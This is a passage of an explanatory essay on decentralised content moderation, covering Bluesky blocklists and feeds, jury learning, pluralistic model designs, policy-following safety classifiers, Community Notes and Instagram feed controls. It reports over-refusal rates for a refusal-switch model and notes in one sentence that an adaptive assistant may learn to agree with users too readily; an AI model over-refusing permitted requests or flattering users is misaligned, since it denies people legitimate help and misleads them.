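These are good reasons to share work, but much of that work involves no contested judgment. A translation of the song, or a list of known scam links, is useful to people of any opinion. Providers could buy both from a common supplier and still disagree about whether to show the video. Lai and Roth propose a similar arrangement, with shared tools and a central hub of paid analysts. They would start with spam and images of child sexual abuse, where people broadly agree, and let communities set their own norms for political content and adult sexual material.

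By Reisman's account, Fukuyama came to favour a similar division, with a lighter form of middleware that leaves pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement to the platforms. But Lai and Roth would give communities a say over sexual material, so even people who agree on sharing the uncontested work have to decide what counts as uncontested.

Keller also noted in her contribution to the 2021 exchange that if every provider relies on the same supplier, the uniformity that middleware was meant to end could return. An expert who explains what the flag means influences how providers will judge the video.

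The cost argument has also weakened since 2021, because a community can now apply its own written policy with a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. But such a model doesn't let the community see what is happening on other servers, or provide someone to respond to emergencies at night.

### People who never open the settings

A central platform can put a warning on a misleading post for everyone who sees it, while middleware shows the warning only to people who subscribe to a fact-checker. Hogg and colleagues note that trust in fact-checkers often divides along party lines, so the people most likely to believe a false post may be the least likely to subscribe.

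The argument is especially strong for children. A fifteen-year-old shouldn't have to know that a protection exists, find the right menu and switch it on. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17.

But this argument supports a good default, which a composable service can also have. Bluesky, for example, applies its own moderation before any outside labeler acts. An adult who dislikes the default can change it without changing it for anyone else. The argument supports a required minimum only where a service has reason to stop people from switching a protection off, as it may with children.

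However, a market of providers might not produce good defaults by itself. Hogg and colleagues worry that most people will never look for a provider, and that the winners will be companies that attract users cheaply and keep them with addictive features. A service could respond by setting standards for any provider it offers as a default, without having to run them all itself.

### When the harm falls on someone else

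Suppose the shopkeeper who wrote about the car ban angers a crowd of people, and one of them posts her home address with a threatening picture. 2,000 people see it. She subscribes to a labeler that hides harassment, so she no longer sees the post, but they still can. Even if 90% of them used the same filter, 200 would not, and anyone who wanted to frighten her would probably be among them. She may also be less safe, because she no longer knows what people are saying about where she lives.

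Hogg and colleagues, who support middleware, concede that hiding harmful content from its target does little to reduce the harm if others can still see it.

Tracy Chou, a software developer who was often harassed on Twitter, built a tool called Block Party. According to *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (2026), Twitter let her block a person who sent her a death threat but gave her no easy way to block everyone who had liked or shared it. Block Party could block them all together. Blocking reduces contact with attackers, which a filter on the target's own screen may not do. But it doesn't delete the threat, and people who have already seen it can keep sharing it.

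Protecting the shopkeeper therefore requires someone to remove the post for everyone, and on a network like Mastodon there may be nobody who can. Roth and Lai explain that moderators on one server can act only on their own copy of a post from elsewhere, and can do little to make the original server act. Servers can act together, as many did when they cut off the extremist platform Gab. They often do this with shared lists of servers to block, but one person Roth and Lai interviewed warned that attackers could use similar lists to silence marginalised groups.

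Few people would defend publishing a shopkeeper's address to frighten her, so that case calls for a floor. Other cases are more contested. Suppose 500 people each send her one rude reply. No single reply breaks a rule, but together they may drive her off the site. Some people will say she joined a public argument and has to put up with rude answers, and others that nobody should have to endure 500 of them. A filter can spare her the replies, but onlookers will still see them and may be discouraged from speaking up.

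In such cases, the argument for a common rule extends beyond things that almost everyone condemns. A filter is enough for the 45 people who would hide the joke about religious dress if they simply don't want to see it. But if they object because the joke encourages contempt for their neighbours, a filter does almost nothing for them, and letting each reader choose has much the same effect as siding with the 55. Removing the joke for everyone sides with the 45. A service could compromise by leaving the joke up without recommending it to strangers, but that would also be a rule for everyone.

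The argument explains why some decisions have to bind everyone, but not what the rule should be. A central body still has to judge how serious the harm is and how much speech to give up to prevent it, and informed people will disagree about both. Anyone who wants a common rule stricter than the law also has to answer Fukuyama's objection about legitimacy.

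## Designs that put many viewpoints inside one system

A service that needs one answer about the joke can still choose whose views go into that answer. A service can also run one model and let each community supply its own standard. Several designs take one of these approaches, and in each, someone makes a choice that other people must accept.

### Choosing a jury

An ordinary toxicity classifier reflects the views of the people who labeled its training data. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets an operator decide whose labels count. The method needs a dataset that records who gave each label. Theirs has 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The raters scored comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) and gave personal details including their gender, race, politics and age.

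The model works much like a film recommender. It predicts the score each rater would give a new comment, using the comment's text and what it has learned about that rater and the rater's groups. The operator describes a jury, usually of twelve, such as six women and six men. The system randomly draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

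Suppose it drew only five juries for the joke about religious dress, and their averages were 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The median is 1.1. A score of 1 means "slightly toxic", so the verdict is "toxic", but the operator can also see that two of the five juries disagreed.

The predictions were off from people's actual scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, who often differ from others of the same race, gender or politics.

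The researchers asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of these juries. Compared with the original labellers, who were 74% White, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, though very few of the original labellers were non-binary. On average, 13.6% of verdicts switched between toxic and non-toxic. The comments whose verdicts switched were more divisive, with random pairs of raters disagreeing on 46.4% of them, compared with 37.2% of the rest.

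Some of those switches may not be due to the new jurors, because the comparison was with an ordinary classifier. A jury model with the dataset's own mix of people might also have disagreed with that classifier on some comments.

This design gives the operator a great deal of power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the make-up of every jury. Their system can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict, which would show a critic whether it depended on one or two seats. But somebody still has to decide how many seats to give members of the religion that the joke mocks, and people who split 55 to 45 over the joke may well split over that too.

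### A main model with community models

An assistant can put several views into one answer, rather than giving a single verdict as a jury does. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) connected a main language model to six smaller community models, each trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or social media. Every community model comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways.

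| Mode | What the main model does | What shapes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton, after the range of views a society finds acceptable | Summarises all the comments | What the main model keeps |
| Steerable | Picks the comment that best fits a value or group the user names, and answers from it | The user's request and the main model's pick |
| Distributional | Calculates answer probabilities once per comment, then mixes them | The weight of each community |

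The mixture is a weighted sum, *d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The main model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after one community's comment, 0.6 after another's and 0.2 after a third's. Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give "yes" a combined probability of 0.53. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give it 0.46, so "no" becomes the more likely answer.

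Feng and colleagues suggest taking the weights from real populations, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. The operator then has to choose the population. For the car ban, that could be only the city's residents or also people who drive in from the suburbs.

In the summarising mode, the main model in effect edits the community models' comments, so a community can have its own model in the system and still have none of that model's comments reflected in the final answer. On average, only 51.2% of the comments were reflected anywhere in the answer, and 33.8% of the answer's sentences contained material that no community model had supplied.

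Feng and colleagues reported that their method increased the coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average. The method did much worse when Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*. They gave seven main models 1,649 health situations, such as someone refusing a vaccine for political reasons, and used software to measure the percentage of relevant values each answer covered.

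| Main model | Alone | With community models | With simulated personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

Adding the community models reduced coverage in six of the seven cases. Zhong and colleagues' own method has a language model invent six characters for each situation, such as a "public health steward" with a utilitarian outlook, and write a comment from each one's point of view. This method covered more values than the community models in all seven cases, and more than the main model alone in five.

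The community models were trained on political news and Reddit, so they may have learned little about health. But the personas also did better on a set of Feng and colleagues' original questions, covering 30.0% of values compared with 22.2%. The main models in these tests are now old, and a stronger one might lose less information when it summarises.

Other researchers have dropped the separate models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to present several viewpoints, partly because running several models for every answer is slow and complicated.

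### Classifiers that accept any policy

With a steerable classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer chooses the written policy and decides what to do with each label. The model also returns its reasoning, which the developer can inspect.

Reasoning about every post takes a lot of computing. OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of all the computing for some of its recent launches. A volunteer labeler could not afford much of this reasoning.

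Smaller models can reduce the cost. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that reads a policy and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Their training method is meant to make the model interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. They report that it matches or beats leading models about a hundred times its size across seven kinds of harm, including hate speech and harassment. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, which released the classifier.

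Later systems have extended the idea. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a default policy covering more than 80 types of risk, which a service can narrow, widen or replace with its own rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) applies user-written rules to the actions of AI agents. When tested on whether an interaction broke the rules, its mid-sized version was correct in 89% of cases on one test and 72% on another.

Long policies are much harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed its rules through invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. A model scored only if it named every rule that the conversation broke, typically about six,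 and no others.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, checking one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Because a mistake on any one of the six rules counts as a failure, a forum that only needs to know whether to hide a post would see fewer errors than these figures show. Checking one rule at a time also helps the smaller model a great deal, but it takes more computing.

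Community rules often have exceptions, however. A religious forum might hide jokes about religious dress unless the teller belongs to the religion. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it shouldn't apply.

### Settings that combine

Another approach replaces the written policy with switches. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents five, designed particularly with minors in mind, that make a model refuse requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror or sex.

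A language model converts text into lists of numbers before processing it. For each category of request it can block, MOSAIC adds a few extra lists, called control tokens, that don't correspond to any word. Training adjusts these lists until the model refuses requests in that category, and leaves the model unchanged. To block alcohol and betting for a fifteen-year-old, a service places the control tokens for both categories in front of the user's message.

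Five switch tokens allow 31 combinations. The researchers trained on combinations of different sizes, capping the number of examples for each size, so that the tokens would still work together. They also penalised the tokens for changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

With one switch on, an eight-billion-parameter model refused 99.8% of the requests it should have refused and 4.3% of those it should have answered. With four on, it refused 100% and 1.8%, respectively. When the researchers put the restrictions in a written instruction instead, the rate of correct refusals fell from 76.7% with one category to 44.5% with four.

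These switches work well together partly because one team trained them together on one model. Classifiers from independent builders may use different scales or measure the same quality twice, as the earlier feed examples showed. Peng and colleagues could prevent these problems in training, but an outside group can't simply add a switch that it built for another model. Users also can't change what the categories mean. The training examples determine what counts as "horror", so a parent who finds that definition too strict can only turn the whole category off.

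### Many standards, one model

Suppose 1,000 communities each write a policy and run it on gpt-oss-safeguard. Each can set whatever standards it likes, so one may welcome a joke that another hides. But the same model interprets all 1,000 policies, so if it can't recognise affectionate jokes within a religious group, every community may make the same mistake.

The model also interprets whatever a policy leaves vague. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that an assistant should recommend expert advice when a user asks a medical question. The rule's author may have meant only people seeking advice about their own health, but the model may also apply it to a student asking how vaccines work. Two communities with different rules about "mockery" likewise depend on the same model's interpretation of the word.

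Other designs also derive their viewpoints from a single model. Jury learning uses one network to predict every juror. Feng and colleagues' six community models all started as copies of Mistral-7B. Chat interfaces that offer several personas usually run them on one underlying model, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026).

How much this matters depends on the reason for wanting many models. Fukuyama objected to a company choosing the standard, and a downloadable model that accepts any policy largely addresses that objection. A community can keep its own copy, which OpenAI cannot change. Such a model does much less to address the fear that widespread use of similar models will narrow how everyone thinks.

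Even the standards may vary less than the design allows. OpenAI released ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A small developer may well adopt them unchanged, in which case OpenAI will have supplied both the model and the standard.

### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, on the social network X, turns many people's ratings into one decision that applies to everyone. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

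Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the core of the system. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n* as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ. When the two have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. The term *i*ₙ is the support for the note that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. The system estimates all these numbers together from the ratings of about 1.5 million people, without labels for who is on the left or right. A note appears if its *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, its *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

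Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Two notes each get 20 ratings, 16 "helpful" and 4 "not helpful".

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Note B | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note B, the average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The formula therefore requires 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, which gives *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. Note B fails both tests, although exactly as many people found it helpful.

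The real system also makes notes with few ratings less likely to appear. By Laprevotte's account, it works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings that add nothing to its score. With *k* real ratings, *i*ₙ shrinks to *k*/(*k* + 9) of its value. Note A's 0.6 becomes 0.41 after 20 ratings, just enough to appear, but after 10 ratings it would be 0.32, which is too low.

If someone writes a note calling the joke about religious dress hateful, and 45% of raters find it helpful, the note would not appear. Even if the split had nothing to do with viewpoint, *i*ₙ could be no higher than 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. Bridging settles close contested judgments by showing no note, which in this case is what the other 55% wanted.

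Most Community Notes are never displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024 and found that X displayed 10.0% of them. Of those displayed, 30.2% later disappeared when their status changed. Laprevotte puts the share of notes displayed at 9% for X and 6% for Meta's version. Meta considers its version too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

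Notes that do appear tend to arrive late. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours after the post. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours, while a typical post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours.

One reason is a shortage of ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that contributors concentrate on a small share of content, which can leave other notes without enough ratings. Laprevotte identified 178,783 notes that would pass the 0.40 test if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. Among the older ones, 44.3% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Since July 2025, X has let outside developers' AI systems submit notes, but people still have to rate them.

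Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. But for notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, so most of the delay would remain.

Arora and colleagues instead reuse finished notes from X. Of 340 claims that had received a note there, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note was ready. The researchers built a prototype labeler that attaches these notes to Bluesky posts. In a test, about 27% of its matches were wrong. Bluesky users could choose whether to subscribe to the labeler, whereas X makes a single decision for everyone.

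Raters supply the judgments in Community Notes, but X chooses the formula and the cut-offs. The formula has only one scale of viewpoints. If the main disagreement among raters is between left and right, a note can pass with support from both while most members of a small religious group reject it. Their ratings would lower its score slightly, but the formula would not require the group's agreement.

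### Personal settings within fixed limits

A service can also let each person adjust a model within limits that someone else sets. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, lets users change many defaults but not the higher-level rules. But an assistant that adapts to its user may learn to agree with them too readily.

How much choice users have depends on the limits placed on their settings. Suppose a service scores crude jokes from 0 to 1, and 100 users each want a different cut-off for hiding them, spread evenly over that scale. If the service allows any setting from 0.3 to 0.7, about 40 users get the cut-off they want. The other 60 have to settle for 0.3 or 0.7, so whoever set those limits has in effect chosen for them.

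The company usually writes the rulebook for a commercial assistant. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it also shapes the assistant's character through its choices of training data and hidden instructions. Lam and colleagues built a tool that lets a company's policy staff write limits as if-then rules, such as removing graphic details from a summary of a violent text, and tested it with 12 safety experts at Apple. The tool makes the limits easier to inspect and revise, but company employees still make the revisions.

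Users could help set the limits instead. Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a news-sharing site inviting members to try out different juries and agree on one. Members could agree on a range of permitted settings in the same way. Those limits would have a better claim to legitimacy than limits a company chose privately, although members who lost the argument would still have to accept them.

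Some limits protect other people, such as one that stops a user from generating 500 insults to send to the shopkeeper. These are hard to enforce on models that people can download. OpenAI attaches a usage policy to gpt-oss-safeguard (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025), but anyone can modify a copy. Feng and colleagues warn that a hateful group could train a community model on its own posts and plug it into the system. A company that hosts its own assistant can enforce its limits, and users who object can only ask for changes or go elsewhere.

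## Who uses the choice, and who ends up deciding

The case for user-built models depends on people choosing among them. Bluesky is a good place to test whether they do, because it offers everyone the choice and makes most of the results public. Anyone can download records of who blocks whom, who subscribes to which list and who has liked which feed.

According to these records, most people choose nothing, and most of those who do choose rely on a few curators. How much this matters depends on what the curators can do and how easily people can leave them.

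### Blocklists and the people who make them

Anyone on Bluesky can publish a blocklist, a list of accounts that every subscriber blocks. For *Open or Blocked Skies?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) downloaded the records of all 34 million Bluesky accounts on April 14, 2025, nineteen months after Bluesky introduced blocklists.

Of the 39,589 blocklists found, a quarter were empty and 56.4% had no subscribers. Only 2.52% of users, or about 860,000 accounts, delegated blocking decisions by subscribing to a list. Five times as many, 12.6%, had blocked an account themselves.

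The 2.52% figure probably understates interest, because many of the 34 million accounts are barely active. Only about 4.7 million had posted at least ten times. If every blocklist subscriber were among them, about 18% of that group would use a blocklist. The real share is lower, since some subscribers read without posting much.

Most blocklist subscribers use the same few lists. The 100 most popular, made by 79 people, cover 66.3% of subscribers. One list alone has 379,036 subscribers, more than 40% of all blocklist users. Subscribing to a list of 1,000 accounts creates 1,000 blocks. Sokoto and colleagues counted about 16 billion blocks created through lists, compared with 119 million that people had made one at a time.

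Some of the popular lists deal largely with questions of fact, such as whether an account sends spam, but others involve contested judgments. Six of the most popular are political, on subjects such as "MAGA", "Elon Musk" and "Far right accounts", and together they have 721,792 subscriptions. Whoever maintains a list of far-right accounts decides who counts as far right, and that decision determines which accounts the list blocks for every subscriber.

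Despite those subjects, left-leaning accounts were about as likely to be on a blocklist as right-leaning ones. Among users with at least ten posts, the figures were 41.3% for left-leaning accounts, 39.5% for right-leaning ones and 26.8% for neutral ones. The software that inferred users' politics was correct in only 76 of the 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, so the small gap between left and right means little.

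Subscribers also agree in advance to the list maker's future decisions. If the maker adds an account, every subscriber blocks it automatically. One careless addition to the most popular list would cut an account off from 379,036 others.

Such mistakes happen, though it is hard to say how often. Sokoto and colleagues found that 31.7% of listed accounts had never posted, and that some of these were on lists meant to stop spam. An account can be a nuisance without posting, for example by following thousands of strangers, so these listings aren't all errors. The paper also cites users who say that list makers added them after little or harmless activity, but there are too few of these complaints to estimate an error rate.

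Being on a block list may harm a person less than the list's subscriber count suggests. Individual and list-based blocks together affect only 0.82% of follow relationships on Bluesky, so most people who block an account weren't following it anyway. The researchers also tracked accounts for four weeks as blocks against them accumulated. After adjusting for earlier popularity and activity, they found that blocked accounts tended to post more afterwards and to gain followers and likes.

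Sokoto and colleagues suggest that people may respond to being blocked by speaking up more, or that their supporters may rally around them. A more ordinary explanation is that someone in a very public argument will attract blocks and new followers at the same time. Adjusting for the account's earlier popularity doesn't remove the effect of the argument.

### Blocks compared with official removals

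Bluesky itself had taken down 950,404 accounts by the same date. Users had blocked 61.5% of these, individually or through a list. Nobody had blocked the other 38.5%, perhaps because the company detected many fake accounts before they bothered anyone. A service that relied only on its users' blocks would have missed those accounts.

Sokoto and colleagues say community moderation on Bluesky is far larger in scale than the company's own enforcement. For every account Bluesky has taken down, about three appear on blocklists, and users have individually blocked about ten.

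But a block only separates two accounts, while a takedown hides an account from everyone who relies on Bluesky's moderation. If each takedown counts as one block by each of the 34 million users, the company's 950,404 takedowns amount to about 32 trillion blocks, roughly 2,000 times the total from blocklists. That comparison overstates the effect of takedowns, since most of those users would never have come across the account. A fairer measure would be how many unwanted posts each system kept people from seeing, but the public records don't include views.

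### Whether each list needs its own model

The researchers also tested whether software could predict who gets blocked. They first trained one general model to identify accounts that anyone had blocked, using 88 features such as an account's number of followers, the topics it posted about, its toxicity and its apparent politics. Half of the accounts in the test had been blocked by somebody.

They measured the result with AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen blocked account a higher score than a randomly chosen unblocked one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The general model scored 0.80, so it would order about 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

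Sokoto and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of 858 blocklists, to predict which accounts were on that list. More than 90% of these models did better than the general one, and half had an AUC above 0.95. The general model had relied mainly on the numbers of followers, likes and posts, so it was partly predicting who was prominent. The list-specific models gave more weight to topics and toxicity.

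This is good evidence that lists have distinct criteria. If their makers had added accounts on a whim, no model could have predicted the additions so well. The paper also concludes that a one-size-fits-all moderation model "would be inappropriate in practice". That is right if "one-size-fits-all" means a single standard for everyone, but it doesn't follow that each list needs a separate model.

The general model had a harder task because people block accounts for different reasons, such as cryptocurrency adverts or insults, and it had to predict their decisions without any information about who made them. A fairer comparison would use one model that also receives the identity of the list as an input. Its predictions could then depend on cryptocurrency adverts for one list and insults for another. Jury learning already does something similar, with one network that predicts the ratings of thousands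 of different people. Sokoto and colleagues did not test such a model, and it might do as well as the 858 separate ones. It might do better on short lists, because it could learn from longer lists with similar aims.

The scores are also hard to compare because each list's model had its own balanced set of accounts. Listed accounts have posted 348 times on average, and accounts that nobody has blocked have posted about five times. If the unlisted accounts in these tests were mostly accounts that rarely post, the task was easy. It would be harder to tell a listed political account from an equally active one that the list's maker had decided to leave off, and the maker's judgment matters most in such cases.

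### Plenty of feeds, few followers

Outsiders were already running tens of thousands of custom feeds on Bluesky in 2024. Two months after Bluesky let outsiders operate labelers, outsiders' labelers were issuing most of the labels on the network, though Bluesky's own labeler was still the most popular. By April 2025, outsiders had issued 34.5 million labels and Bluesky had issued 12.3 million.

However, many of the outside labels may have reached few people, because users must opt in to them, while Bluesky's official service is the default (*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, 2026).

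*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) has the most recent count of feeds, with 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators in January 2026. The network's public data doesn't show who uses a feed, so the paper counts the people who had liked it. More than 39,000 feeds had no likes. Among the others, the median was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

| | Blocklists, April 2025 | Custom feeds, January 2026 |
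|---|---|---|
| Number available | 39,589 | 88,302 |
| Share that nobody had subscribed to or liked | 56.4% | 44.4% |
| Share of accounts that had subscribed to or liked any | 2.52% | At most 4% |
| Most popular | 379,036 subscribers | 50,757 likes |

The 4% is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody liked more than one feed. But many people use a feed without liking it. Rudy Fraser, the founder of Blacksky, reported in 2023 that its original feed had 2,291 likes, while 23,000 people had viewed Blacksky in three months, or about ten viewers for every like. At that ratio, a feed with three likes would still have only about 30 viewers over three months.

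In *Stuck in the middleware with you*, Hallinan, Rothenstein and John (2025) examined the uptake of feeds, labels, moderation lists and starter packs (bundles of accounts that help newcomers decide whom to follow). They found considerable interest in providing these services, especially for online subcultures and left-leaning users, but very little demand for them. In their view, such middleware would need much better ways to earn money before it could work as an ordinary market. Communities could support it in other ways, but those are hard to scale up.

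The creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed mostly work unpaid. One of the largest news feeds earned its creator an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year, and the creator gave away about half. A developer whose tool hosts thousands of feeds said donations no longer covered the server costs.

Part of the problem may be Bluesky's design. Seven of the 24 creators interviewed wanted the company to do more to help people find feeds. One complained that a new user who opens the "Feeds" tab sees the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Bluesky's own Discover feed has also had better data, because the company could see which posts people clicked on. Bluesky has recently begun to share some of this data with feed developers.

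Supporters of middleware can also plausibly argue that, after two decades with feeds they couldn't change, people may have stopped looking for a choice. But people who join a small network that advertises "algorithmic choice" are presumably more interested in it than the average Instagram user, so the same tools might be even less popular elsewhere.

Low uptake may not trouble Masnick, who says at Techdirt that his main interest is empowering users who want to take control. But that doesn't settle what everyone else should get.

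### The effort of building a feed

Newer tools should make choosing easier. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets Bluesky users describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules, which the user can edit. The system collects posts from those sources and scores them against the rules. The user also sets how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

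In *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026), 15 Bluesky users, mostly academics, tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days and built 36 feeds. One participant who was very experienced with other feed builders said Bonsai had produced an almost finished feed in five minutes, while the older tools would have taken hours. The feeds were also reasonably accurate. Annotators compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and rated 70% of them relevant or better, but said 7% should have been excluded.

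Participants were less keen on maintaining their feeds. Four put real effort into improving theirs and thought it worthwhile. Five made minimal edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One of the lighter users said that "having too much individual control is too much effort".

Some wishes were also hard to write down. One participant struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when the people living through it couldn't ignore it.

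A few participants felt they already had enough control on ordinary platforms because they were careful about what they clicked on. They have a point, since someone who regularly presses "not interested" is shaping their feed, even though the company decides what to infer from those presses. This makes it harder to count how many people "choose".

The proportions are only suggestive because there were so few participants. But the participants were volunteers who already used Bluesky and agreed to spend time on the problem, and most of them still didn't want to keep adjusting a feed, so casual users will probably do less. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, call usability "a major barrier to adoption". Their system, Pilot, places its controls inside the Bluesky feed so people can make changes while they browse instead of going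 to a separate page.

### Controls that a central platform offers

Instagram is trying something similar but still does the ranking itself. Its "Your Algorithm" feature lets users name topics they want to see more or less of. The feature has reached the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. In June 2026 Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, showed prototypes that would open the feature when users pull down on the feed or swipe up on a short video, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

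Users of this feature can ask for more cycling and less football, but they can't replace the system that ranks the posts. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes models that predict, for instance, how likely someone is to swipe through a whole set of pictures. A "Hide" button removes a post and helps limit similar ones, but Meta decides what counts as similar. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* cautions that the company's ranking might still make most decisions.

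That ranking matters a great deal on Instagram. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Reaches 3 Billion Monthly Users* reports that people spend more than half their time there watching videos, mostly from accounts they don't follow. Topic controls also do little about contested judgments. A user who asks for less comedy will see fewer jokes of every kind, including those about religious dress, but can't tell Instagram which jokes are hateful.

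Social Media Today predicts that many people will say they want this kind of control and then not use it. It offers no figures, but the experience on Bluesky is consistent with this. Still, even if only 1% of Instagram's 3 billion monthly users chose a topic, that would be 30 million people. Bluesky had about 40 million users in October 2025, just over 1 million of them active each day, according to *Paper Skygest*. A weak control on a very large platform may therefore give some choice to more people than a strong one on a small network.

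Good public figures on how many people change an assistant's defaults are hard to find, and it isn't obvious what to count. One person might save a permanent instruction to be blunt. Another might ask once for the strongest case against abortion, which also overrides a default. Counting only saved settings would miss the second person and probably understate how often people choose to change an assistant's behaviour, but counting every such request would include many people who didn't know there was a default.

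### Whether a few curators can serve many people

The fact that 79 people made the most popular blocklists doesn't weaken the case for user-built models. Masnick always expected most users to rely on organisations they trust. On a centralised service, one company would make these decisions for everybody, so 79 makers are still an improvement for anyone worried about concentrated power. Each maker also decides only for people who have subscribed.

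The For You feed shows how many people one curator can reach. Its daily audience equals about 7% of the roughly 1 million people who like something on Bluesky each day, and MySky's is nearly as large. Spacecowboy spends about $30 a month running For You and estimates that its single PC could serve every active user on the network if some calculations were simplified.

If everyone on Bluesky switched to one hobbyist's feed, that hobbyist would be ranking posts for the whole network. Bluesky's open design would then have produced something close to a unified model, run by a person with no formal duty to its users. Users' main remaining safeguard would be their ability to leave.

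Leaving a feed is fairly easy, since a user can remove one and pin another without losing followers or posts. The most popular feeds also change. Fraser reported that Blacksky's original feed was the most liked in July 2023 but fell to sixth within a few months. Zhou and colleagues noted that For You had become the most liked by September 2026. But people can only switch to feeds they know about, and the creators' complaints about the "Feeds" tab suggest that many users know of very few.

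Users may also have to leave when they don't want to. In 2024 one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds. In a March 2026 post that Spacecowboy reproduces, its developer said that SkyFeed was struggling and that he needed to find a solution. If a tool like that shuts down, thousands of unrelated feeds can disappear together.

Blocklists are harder to leave, mainly because subscribers may never realise that they have a reason to. Users of a feed can see the bad posts it includes, but subscribers to a blocklist don't see the accounts it wrongly blocks, and they are unlikely to miss people they had never heard of. Leaving can also be technically difficult. Sokoto and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint that users had no easy way to delete their blocks after a list's creator had left or been suspended.

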